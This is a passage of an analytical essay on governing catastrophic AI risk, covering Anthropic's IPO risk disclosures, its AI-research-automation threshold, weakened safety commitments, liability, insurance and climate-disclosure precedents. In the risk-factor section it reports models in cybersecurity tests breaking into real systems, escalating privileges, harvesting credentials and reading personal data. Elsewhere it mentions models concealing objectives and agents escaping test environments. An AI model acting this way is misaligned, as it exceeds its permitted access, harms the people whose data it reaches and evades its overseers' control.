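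The American fines are tiny beside the companies' revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 as $16,956 million, or about $184 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million roughly every eight minutes. Alphabet, with revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, takes in the same amount in a little over one minute. The European maximum, at 3 percent of revenue, is much larger. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.2 billion, and 3 percent of that is almost exactly $1 billion.

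A small fine can matter if the publicity does more damage than the payment, as companies found with breach notification laws. But a developer that considered only the fine would not delay a profitable model to avoid paying $1 million.

### Human extinction as a risk factor

Ordinary companies' annual reports contain very few warnings about losing control of AI. In its prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The company describes autonomous systems that could act harmfully at scale without anyone intervening, and models that have become better at concealing their objectives. It also warns that misaligned models, which have aims their developers did not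 intend, could undermine its safety research, since Claude increasingly does that research.

The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing fill more than 90 pages. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. Some of the warnings describe events that had already happened. During cybersecurity tests, four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models were pursuing their own goals or trying to evade oversight.

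Readers have interpreted this candour differently. The State of AI, a website on the industry, argues that warning about extinction used to carry little risk for Anthropic and even helped its image, but that the company is legally liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks the company still played down the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with models' aims as ordinary engineering problems.

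Anthropic's prospectus may warn of extinction more because of legal liability than courage. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, and a lawyer who left extinction out would have had to explain why investors didn't need to know what he believed. The prospectus therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders had already recognized the risk in public, but it is poor evidence of how much they would give up to reduce it. In the same document, Anthropic concedes that its success depends on building the best models and that their capabilities may outpace its safety measures.

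OpenAI has no public equivalent. *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in June that the company had begun the process of going public, but *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported in September that it would not list in 2026.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had reached one of its own danger thresholds, the one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic singles out this capability because faster research could bring on all the other dangers before safeguards are ready.

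A company can meet the threshold in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. Or the company could "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

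In Anthropic's example of doubled progress, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the developer achieves that in one year. Researchers who become twice as productive do not necessarily double progress, because they may still have to wait for computers.

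In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, the independent evaluator, read the private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to 2, and METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

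METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk. The review also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. METR could not show the public much of its reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

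That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help a rival do the same. But it means outsiders will know least about this danger when it is growing fastest. Banks were also reluctant to share their loss data for fear of helping competitors, but a bank that kept its fraud losses secret mostly endangered itself.

Anthropic's position changed across successive versions of the prospectus in just over two weeks. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before, and added that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". In a safety report published the day before, Anthropic had judged, though with uncertainty, that its newest model,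 Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements can both be true because the 10 November announcement concerned the company's direction rather than a single model. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Counting expectations was sensible because benchmarks measure existing models. A company that waited for them to show a doubling would act after much of the acceleration had happened. But outsiders cannot check a forecast unless the company shares it.

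Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It must get a full outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model that meets the threshold. These duties come from a policy that the board can change after consulting the Trust.

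### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's original, stricter policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with two lists. One contains the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and the other contains more demanding measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt but "cannot commit to following" alone.

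Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while the others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It could add that a promise it expected to break was worth little, and that stating its plans honestly was better.

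This reasoning is weak because every company can use it. In 2025, OpenAI similarly wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each developer's caution depends on the others', none of them has to be cautious first. A unilateral promise was valuable mainly because it applied even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

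Anthropic kept one version of the old promise. It will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained if two conditions hold. It must have built or be about to build a model over the research threshold, and it must have clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. Anthropic may have been close to meeting the first condition since November. The second depends on its own judgement of its rivals, and it may never have clear evidence about them.

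Anthropic had loosened its rules before. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it announced that the standard was in effect. Each change had a reasonable explanation, and the company published both, but a rule does not constrain a company much if the company changes it when it becomes hard to meet.

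Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro also tested a voluntary promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other developers promised to be open about safety. In March 2025, Google made the model available without a safety report and published one about three weeks later. It called the first release experimental. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its promise, but they had no power to penalize it.

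On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It criticized Anthropic for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organizers also cited the February decision. According to The Next Web, the signers included both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. This suggests that distrust of the company extends beyond one school of thought, though the signers may have had very different reasons.

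Anthropic's usual defence is that its safeguards are strong. When its researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its scaling policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It can also point to goals it has met. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, nearly three months early, the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was to match or beat all the outside participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this goal, though the goal was specific enough that it could have failed.

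### Releases that companies held back

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying its latest model. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that researchers would have six more weeks to improve the safeguards, and that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Its classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to misuse a model, did not yet meet the standard Amodei thought more capable models required. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Limiting internal use is more unusual than delaying a release, because the company relies on its models for research and a model can do harm inside a company before it reaches customers.

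At the rate of its last reported quarter, Anthropic takes in about $7.7 billion in six weeks. If the delay costs it even 1 percent of that, it loses $77 million. That is 77 times California's maximum fine for one violation, so the threat of that fine cannot explain the decision.

Anthropic's scaling policy cannot explain the six-week delay. Nothing in the policy's list of plans required it, and the policy sets no threshold for hacking, one of the dangers that prompted the delay. Anthropic had merely clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The delay is good evidence that catastrophic risk affects decisions at Anthropic, but it only weakly suggests that the written commitments do.

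Other motives may have contributed. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a model that broke into a customer's network in its first week on the market would have badly hurt the sale. The company was also short of computing capacity. It spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter, at a much higher price than under long contracts, so postponing a popular product may have cost it less than usual. Amodei says the company accepts costly delays to show rivals that responsible practice is possible. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the summer's escapes from testing environments, at Anthropic and elsewhere, had given him good reason to worry.

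Companies also held back other releases in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected organizations because of its skill at hacking, and in the autumn OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed its safety tests. In all three cases the companies were responding to faults or abilities that they had observed in a particular model. In November, by contrast, Anthropic decided that a forecast was enough to meet a threshold. So far the forecast has led only to a sentence in a prospectus and a promise of further reports.

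To address the longer-term danger, Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones. It has also placed evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture inside the company, with access much like an employee's. They could notice a fault that the company missed, but Anthropic invited them and controls much of what they can publish.

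### Too little restraint, or a way to shut out rivals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) also set out proposals for federal law. Johnson describes two that Amodei is open to: limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, and blocking new models until their safeguards are ready. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for building safer technology. A federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is necessary.

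David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase describes a regulator that ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. Sacks's accusation is that a leading company wants rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

The motive is plausible, but the existing laws don't fit it well. The main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing small developers unnecessary work. A pause is harder to judge. It would hurt the leading companies most at first, because they have the models it would block. But it could preserve their lead if the rules let them keep selling their current models while challengers waited for permission to release better ones. Lawmakers could check for capture by asking whether a rule stops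 the strongest company before the others.

Critics on the other side think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but rejects its view that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligent AI safe requires an international agreement, because it will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though the company has not published a test for deciding that.

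## Harm to outsiders: directors' duties, liability, insurance and the climate precedent

Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project disagree about how far to slow AI development, but both want governments to act, partly because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Even a developer with no competitors would have a weak financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it can lose only what it owns and other people would bear the rest of the damage.

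Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of its models causes $1 trillion in harm. The company could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year on better security.

| | Public | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Value of halving the chance | $500 million | $50 million |
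| Result after paying $300 million | $200 million gain | $250 million loss |

The managers might fully understand the danger and still reject the precaution. Halving the chance saves shareholders 0.05 percent of the company's value each year, so the precaution would pay for itself only if the company were worth more than $600 billion.

The example includes only financial effects. A large enough disaster would also kill shareholders and managers, and many of them would pay something to avoid that. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because they are few compared with everyone else at risk.

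The usual legal remedies are directors' duties, liability for the harm and compulsory insurance. The same figures show roughly how much difference each would make.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives directors a duty of oversight. According to *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a guide for boards by the law firm Akin Gump, directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to set up a system that reports risks to them, or if they set one up and consciously fail to monitor it. The duty is named after a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company. The court set a high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", so directors who try in good faith but do the job badly are not liable.

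Lawsuits after data breaches show how high that bar is. In 2018 Marriott disclosed that hackers had spent four years in a reservation system that held details of up to 500 million guests. A Delaware court dismissed the suit against its directors in 2021. SolarWinds shareholders seemed to have a stronger case, alleging that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the 26 months before the Russian attack became public. The court dismissed that suit too, in 2022. A board committee had received at least one briefing, and the judge did not consider poor oversight to be bad faith. Yahoo's former directors and officers settled a similar suit for $29 million in 2019, a rare exception.

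Shareholder suits have had more success when a company had one central danger and its board had no system for hearing about it. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Delaware's supreme court let a suit go ahead in 2019 because the shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, shareholders sued and settled in 2021 for $237.5 million. A frontier developer's board might be vulnerable to a similar suit if it never asked about dangerous capabilities. But the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI receive regular reports on these capabilities, and the duty of oversight requires little more than that.

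The directors' insurers paid the Boeing settlement to the company itself, because shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf. None of the money was for the families of the dead. The judge acknowledged that this might seem callous, but wrote that corporate law recognizes "another set of victims: Boeing as an enterprise, and its stockholders".

In 2024 another Delaware case tested whether directors must consider harm to the wider economy. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so Meta's directors should not pursue profits that damage the others. The court dismissed the suit and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. The directors of the imaginary developer could probably still buy the $300 million precaution, since courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good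 faith, but neither shareholders nor anyone else could make them buy it.

Directors must make a good-faith effort to keep the company within the law, even when breaking it would be profitable. If a statute requires a precaution, the board must therefore oversee it. California's SB 53 has this effect because it requires developers to follow their published frameworks. Without such a statute, the duty of oversight "requires attention without specifying conclusions", as the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026) puts it in lecture slides. Leo Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, argues that outside regulation remains important for balancing AI's benefits and risks, and warns against letting corporations undermine it.

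Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form that widens what directors may consider. According to Anthropic's prospectus, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors can therefore count the public's $500 million as a reason to spend $300 million.

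However, people outside the company cannot sue to enforce this balance. Delaware law allows only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares to do so, or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Even these shareholders would usually lose, because a decision satisfies the duty if the directors are informed and have no personal interest in it, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The legal form permits directors to protect outsiders, which they mostly could already, and imposes a balancing duty that is very hard to enforce.

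A public benefit corporation must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's reports describe effort rather than results, and that its prospectus treats harms only as possible costs to the company. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to everyone else. His existing register of 103 AI risks records who was harmed, such as Kenyan workers who had to label traumatic material. This statement would give outsiders information they now lack, but a register of past harms would help least with a catastrophe that has never happened.

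### Making the company pay

In most accident cases, victims must show that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the company must pay for the harm it caused even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. The rule could suit AI because victims would not have to identify which precaution the company should have taken with an unfamiliar technology.

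Strict liability would solve the problem if the developer could pay any sum. Its expected bill would then be $1 billion a year, so halving the chance of a catastrophe would save it $500 million a year. But the company would be bankrupt after paying the first $100 billion. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court awards. The $100 million in the table is already based on shareholders losing everything in the catastrophe, so a stricter rule cannot raise it.

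Japan's nuclear law made TEPCO strictly liable for nuclear accidents, with no upper limit, but this did not lead the company to prepare for a large tsunami. The Fukushima disaster has cost more than ¥20 trillion, far more than TEPCO could pay, so the government financed the compensation and took control of the company in 2012.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI companies could survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Most of the start-ups probably could not, and the survival of Anthropic and OpenAI depended on whether investors would give them more money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, so it could now pay a $20 billion claim from cash, but not a $1 trillion one. Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly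 $800 billion on computing, and if it went bankrupt, its computing suppliers might compete with victims for whatever was left.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed getting round this limit by charging companies for near misses. Suppose that for every catastrophe there are 100 smaller accidents that could have become one. The imaginary developer would have such an accident about once every ten years. The catastrophe would cost $900 billion more than the company could pay, so a court would add a hundredth of that, $9 billion, to the damages for each accident, which the company could afford. The added damages would average $900 million a year, which together with the original $100 million equals the public's expected loss.

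The proposal depends on the figure of 100, but nobody knows the true figure. A court that guessed 1,000 would charge a tenth as much. Some catastrophes might also happen without a near miss, or after one that the developer could hide. The proposal would still give companies a reason to prevent accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

Trout considers other problems more serious than judgment-proof companies, and these would remain even if developers had more money. Developers are racing for customers. Each one pays the full cost of its safety research, while rivals share the benefit. Each also has too little reason to prevent an accident, because some of the damage would fall on the reputation of the whole industry. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

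### What insurers can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance makes more money available to victims and gives an insurer a reason to prevent the harm it would have to pay for. Insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or charge it less if it takes precautions. But an insured company also has less reason to be careful because someone else will pay, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh moral hazard, and that this is most likely for rare disasters that harm people other than the policyholder.

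Suppose the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of cover. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, a fair premium is $20 million a year, and halving that chance would save $10 million. This raises the precaution's value to the company from $50 million to $60 million, which is still far less than it costs. Lower premiums alone would therefore not persuade the company to take the precaution, and the insurer would have to require it as a condition of cover.

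Insurers do not offer a much larger policy. Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which also has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. Existing policies also generally exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary legal cost, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain claims.

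Insurers have meanwhile been withdrawing from smaller AI risks. In 2025 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. By July 2026 insurers appeared to be "gearing up to exclude AI risk", according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most customers had not checked their policies.

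Lyons (*Arising Out of AI?*, 2026) expects disputes over what these exclusions cover, because companies now use AI to write advertisements and screen job applicants. If a policy excludes every claim "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse to pay for an ordinary discrimination suit because AI software sorted the applications. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour.

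An insurance exclusion can draw executives' attention to a risk, because a finance director who loses cover has to decide whether to bear the risk or reduce it. But companies can no longer count on an insurer to inspect their use of AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build an AI insurance market, mainly so that more companies will adopt the technology. A policy could achieve that aim without preventing catastrophes, or vice versa.

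### Nuclear liability pools

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers could not cover the worst accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with government backing. Today each reactor's owner buys $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors share the excess, up to about $166 million per reactor, or about $16 billion in total. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Act caps the industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything above that.

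*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how nuclear law directs all claims to the reactor's operator, whoever was at fault. Victims therefore know whom to sue, and the operator cannot escape liability by blaming a supplier. Reactor owners also share the payments, so each has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners set up an institute to inspect their reactors, though they also wanted to head off tougher regulation.

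The cap leaves the original gap in place for the worst accidents. Critics have long called the cap a subsidy, because the public bears losses above $16 billion without receiving a premium. Trout suggests that for AI the government could charge developers for this last layer. In the example, the company and its insurer can pay $120 billion between them, so the government would bear the other $880 billion, for which a fair premium is $880 million a year. Halving the chance of an accident would cut that premium by $440 million. Together with the earlier $60 million, this would make the precaution worth the full $500 million to the company.

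This works only if the government can tell that the chance has halved. Nuclear engineers could at least study the failure rates of valves and pumps, though their early estimates were poor. AI models change every few months, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident". A premium based on the wrong probability would give developers the wrong incentive, and they would lobby for a low premium.

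Trout recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, through a single specialized insurer, preferably one they own jointly. No developer could use an insurer it owned alone, since its losses would still be paid with its own money. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research. The article also describes how insurers in other fields have underpriced risks to win customers and rewarded them for superficial compliance. A single insurer would not have to compete on price, but nobody would be there to expose its mistakes. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout accepts that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

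### Can a company govern a catastrophe?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks that preventing an AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance. He made the case in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), soon after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, reported the argument that December. It runs roughly as follows:

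1. A company that is serious about a social purpose has to restrain both its investors and its executives. Ordinary corporate governance does not do this.
2. Unusual structures tend to give way to the profit motive over time, which the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". Nobody has yet designed one that reliably resists it.
3. Independent directors are not enough, because a director with no stake in the profits may also have no strong reason to pursue the social goal.
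4. If AI becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for even a well-meaning board to "pull the plug".
5. Governments therefore have to regulate catastrophic risks, and good corporate governance can help only during the transition.

Tallarita suggests that boards need "cognitive distance", meaning directors who see the risks differently from the people who build AI. He also thinks the best hope for private governance is to make safety profitable, which in the example means raising the $50 million.

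Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI is more hopeful about what a company can do. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he recommends the Three Lines Model, which many banks use. The first line is the staff who build and sell the product and have to manage its risks. The second is specialists who help them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, a team independent of management that reports directly to the board.

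The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable that report is. Auditors at a frontier developer could sit in on safety decisions, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own framework. Schuett points out that researchers who test a model often want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result. Employees could also report concerns to the auditors without revealing secrets outside the company.

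The studies that Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls and less fraud. They mostly concern financial matters, for which auditors have settled methods, and the association may arise because well-run companies have better auditors. Schuett accepts that internal audit slows decisions, that senior managers can capture it, and that few people understand both auditing and AI. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions such as how much technical information auditors should see and how often they should report. AI companies may not have to set up internal audit when they go public. The New York Stock Exchange requires it, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic plans to list, withdrew a similar proposal in 2013.

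Schuett also thinks developers should not "grade their own homework" and that governments will eventually have to regulate them. Schuett and Tallarita disagree mainly about what a well-informed board would do. Schuett focuses on the gap between what executives and directors know, and assumes that better-informed directors would make safer decisions. Tallarita is more concerned that the company's interests differ from the public's, which would remain true even if the directors knew everything.

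Schuett and Tallarita even draw different lessons from the same event, the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman. Schuett notes that the directors reportedly felt Altman had withheld information, which an auditor might have found. Tallarita emphasizes that investors, including Microsoft, helped reverse the board's decision.

The imaginary developer shows when each of them would be right. If its auditors confirm that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, shareholders still lose by buying the precaution, and a board that puts them first will refuse it. If the auditors find that the chance is 1 in 100, halving it is worth $500 million to shareholders, and the same board should buy the precaution. The decision changes when the chance reaches 6 in 1,000. Internal audit can therefore help a lot when managers have badly underestimated a danger to the company itself, but much less when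 their estimate is correct and outsiders would bear most of the harm.

### Turning climate change into a financial risk

If companies act mainly on losses to themselves, one way to get them to act on a public harm is to describe it as a loss to them. The most ambitious attempt so far concerns climate change. In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, argued in a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London, "Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon", that most of the damage would come too late to matter to the people making decisions. Central bankers looked two or three years ahead when they set interest rates, and perhaps ten when they considered the stability of banks.

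Carney then described three ways in which climate change could cost financial companies money much sooner:

- Physical risks are losses from floods, storms and other damage. Insured losses from weather had already risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion, after inflation.
- Transition risks are losses in the value of assets such as coal mines as governments and markets move away from fossil fuels.
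- Liability risks arise if victims of climate change sue the companies they hold responsible.

Carney also chaired the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators. In December 2015 it created the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures under the businessman Michael Bloomberg. In 2017 the task force recommended 11 disclosures about how companies govern and manage climate risk, how it affects their strategy, and what they measure. It also asked companies to explain how they might fare under different amounts of warming.

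This gave climate change several advantages that catastrophic AI risk mostly lacks. Companies had a shared set of definitions and a reason to involve the finance director and the board. Central banks, which had no authority over emissions, could take an interest because financial stability was already their job. By the task force's count, the share of large companies that made at least five of the 11 disclosures rose from 18 percent for 2020 to 58 percent for 2022, though only 4 percent made all 11.

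As with the Year 2000 filings, more disclosure is weak evidence of changed behaviour. Better evidence comes from Britain, which made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions from 2013. Benedikt Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that these companies then cut their emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European companies. But that law made companies report the harm they caused, whereas the task force asked them to report emissions mainly as a guide to their own risks.

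### What the financial figures left out

Suppose a cement works emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the worldwide damage from each tonne at about $190, so the works causes about $190 million of harm a year. Most of it will fall on people who have no connection with the company. If the government charges nothing for emissions, the company pays for none of this harm. A charge of $50 a tonne would make it pay $50 million a year.

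The company can also reduce its financial risk without reducing the harm, for example by selling the works to a private owner who keeps it running. Hardy and Maguire's account of risk translation would predict this, since the company is now managing the loss in value rather than the warming.

Financial risk also depends on politics. If investors stop expecting a charge on emissions, the company's transition risk falls and it has less to disclose, even though the works still causes the same $190 million of damage. A government that weakens its climate policy therefore also weakens the financial case for taking climate change seriously. Similarly, liability risk for AI developers lasts only as long as courts and lawmakers are willing to make them pay.

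### The SEC's climate rule

In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made the task force's approach partly compulsory for American companies. It would have required them to disclose how they managed climate risks and how severe weather affected their finances. Larger companies would also have had to report material greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and energy use. The commissioners had dropped an earlier proposal to include emissions from suppliers and customers. They justified the rule as a way to inform investors, because the SEC's job is to protect investors, not the climate.

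Opponents disputed that justification. Twenty-five states and several industry groups challenged the rule, while 18 states and the District of Columbia supported it, according to GRC Report's *Eighth Circuit Keeps SEC Climate Disclosure Rule on Hold Until Agency Acts*. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 while the courts considered the challenge, so no company had to comply.

After the change of government, the SEC stopped defending the rule in March 2025. That July it asked the court to decide the case anyway. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program calls this unusual, since the agency could have withdrawn the rule itself. The court refused in September and put the case on hold until the SEC reconsidered the rule or resumed its defence.

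On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its entire climate disclosure rule (Deloitte, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule*, 2026). It had already told the court that commissioners were concerned that the rule exceeded their authority (Ballotpedia, *SEC moves to rescind 2024 climate disclosure rule*, 2026). State financial officers who welcomed the proposal cited an estimate that it would save companies more than $7.9 billion. The main objection to the rule was that "The Commission is not a climate regulator" (quoted in West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*).

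The public could comment until 3 August. A week later, no court had ruled on whether the 2024 rule was lawful, according to OneStop ESG's *SEC Climate Rule Status Update* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) expects that rescission could end the case without a ruling, but investors and campaigners could then challenge the rescission in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had sued to stop the rule, asked the court in May to strike it down even though the SEC planned to withdraw it. A future commission would find it harder to reverse a judgment against the SEC's authority than a vote to rescind the rule.

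The rule was easy to reverse partly because its justification was that investors needed the information. Once a majority of commissioners thought the existing materiality test already gave investors enough information, they had no other reason to keep the rule, however much harm emissions caused. The rule also never took effect, so companies did not hire staff or build systems that would have made repeal less attractive. State breach notification laws, which do not depend on what investors need to know, have lasted longer, and reversing them would take votes in fifty legislatures.

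Repeal would not end climate disclosure in the United States. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) advises companies that they must still disclose climate matters that are material to their business, as they had to before 2024, and some states have their own requirements.
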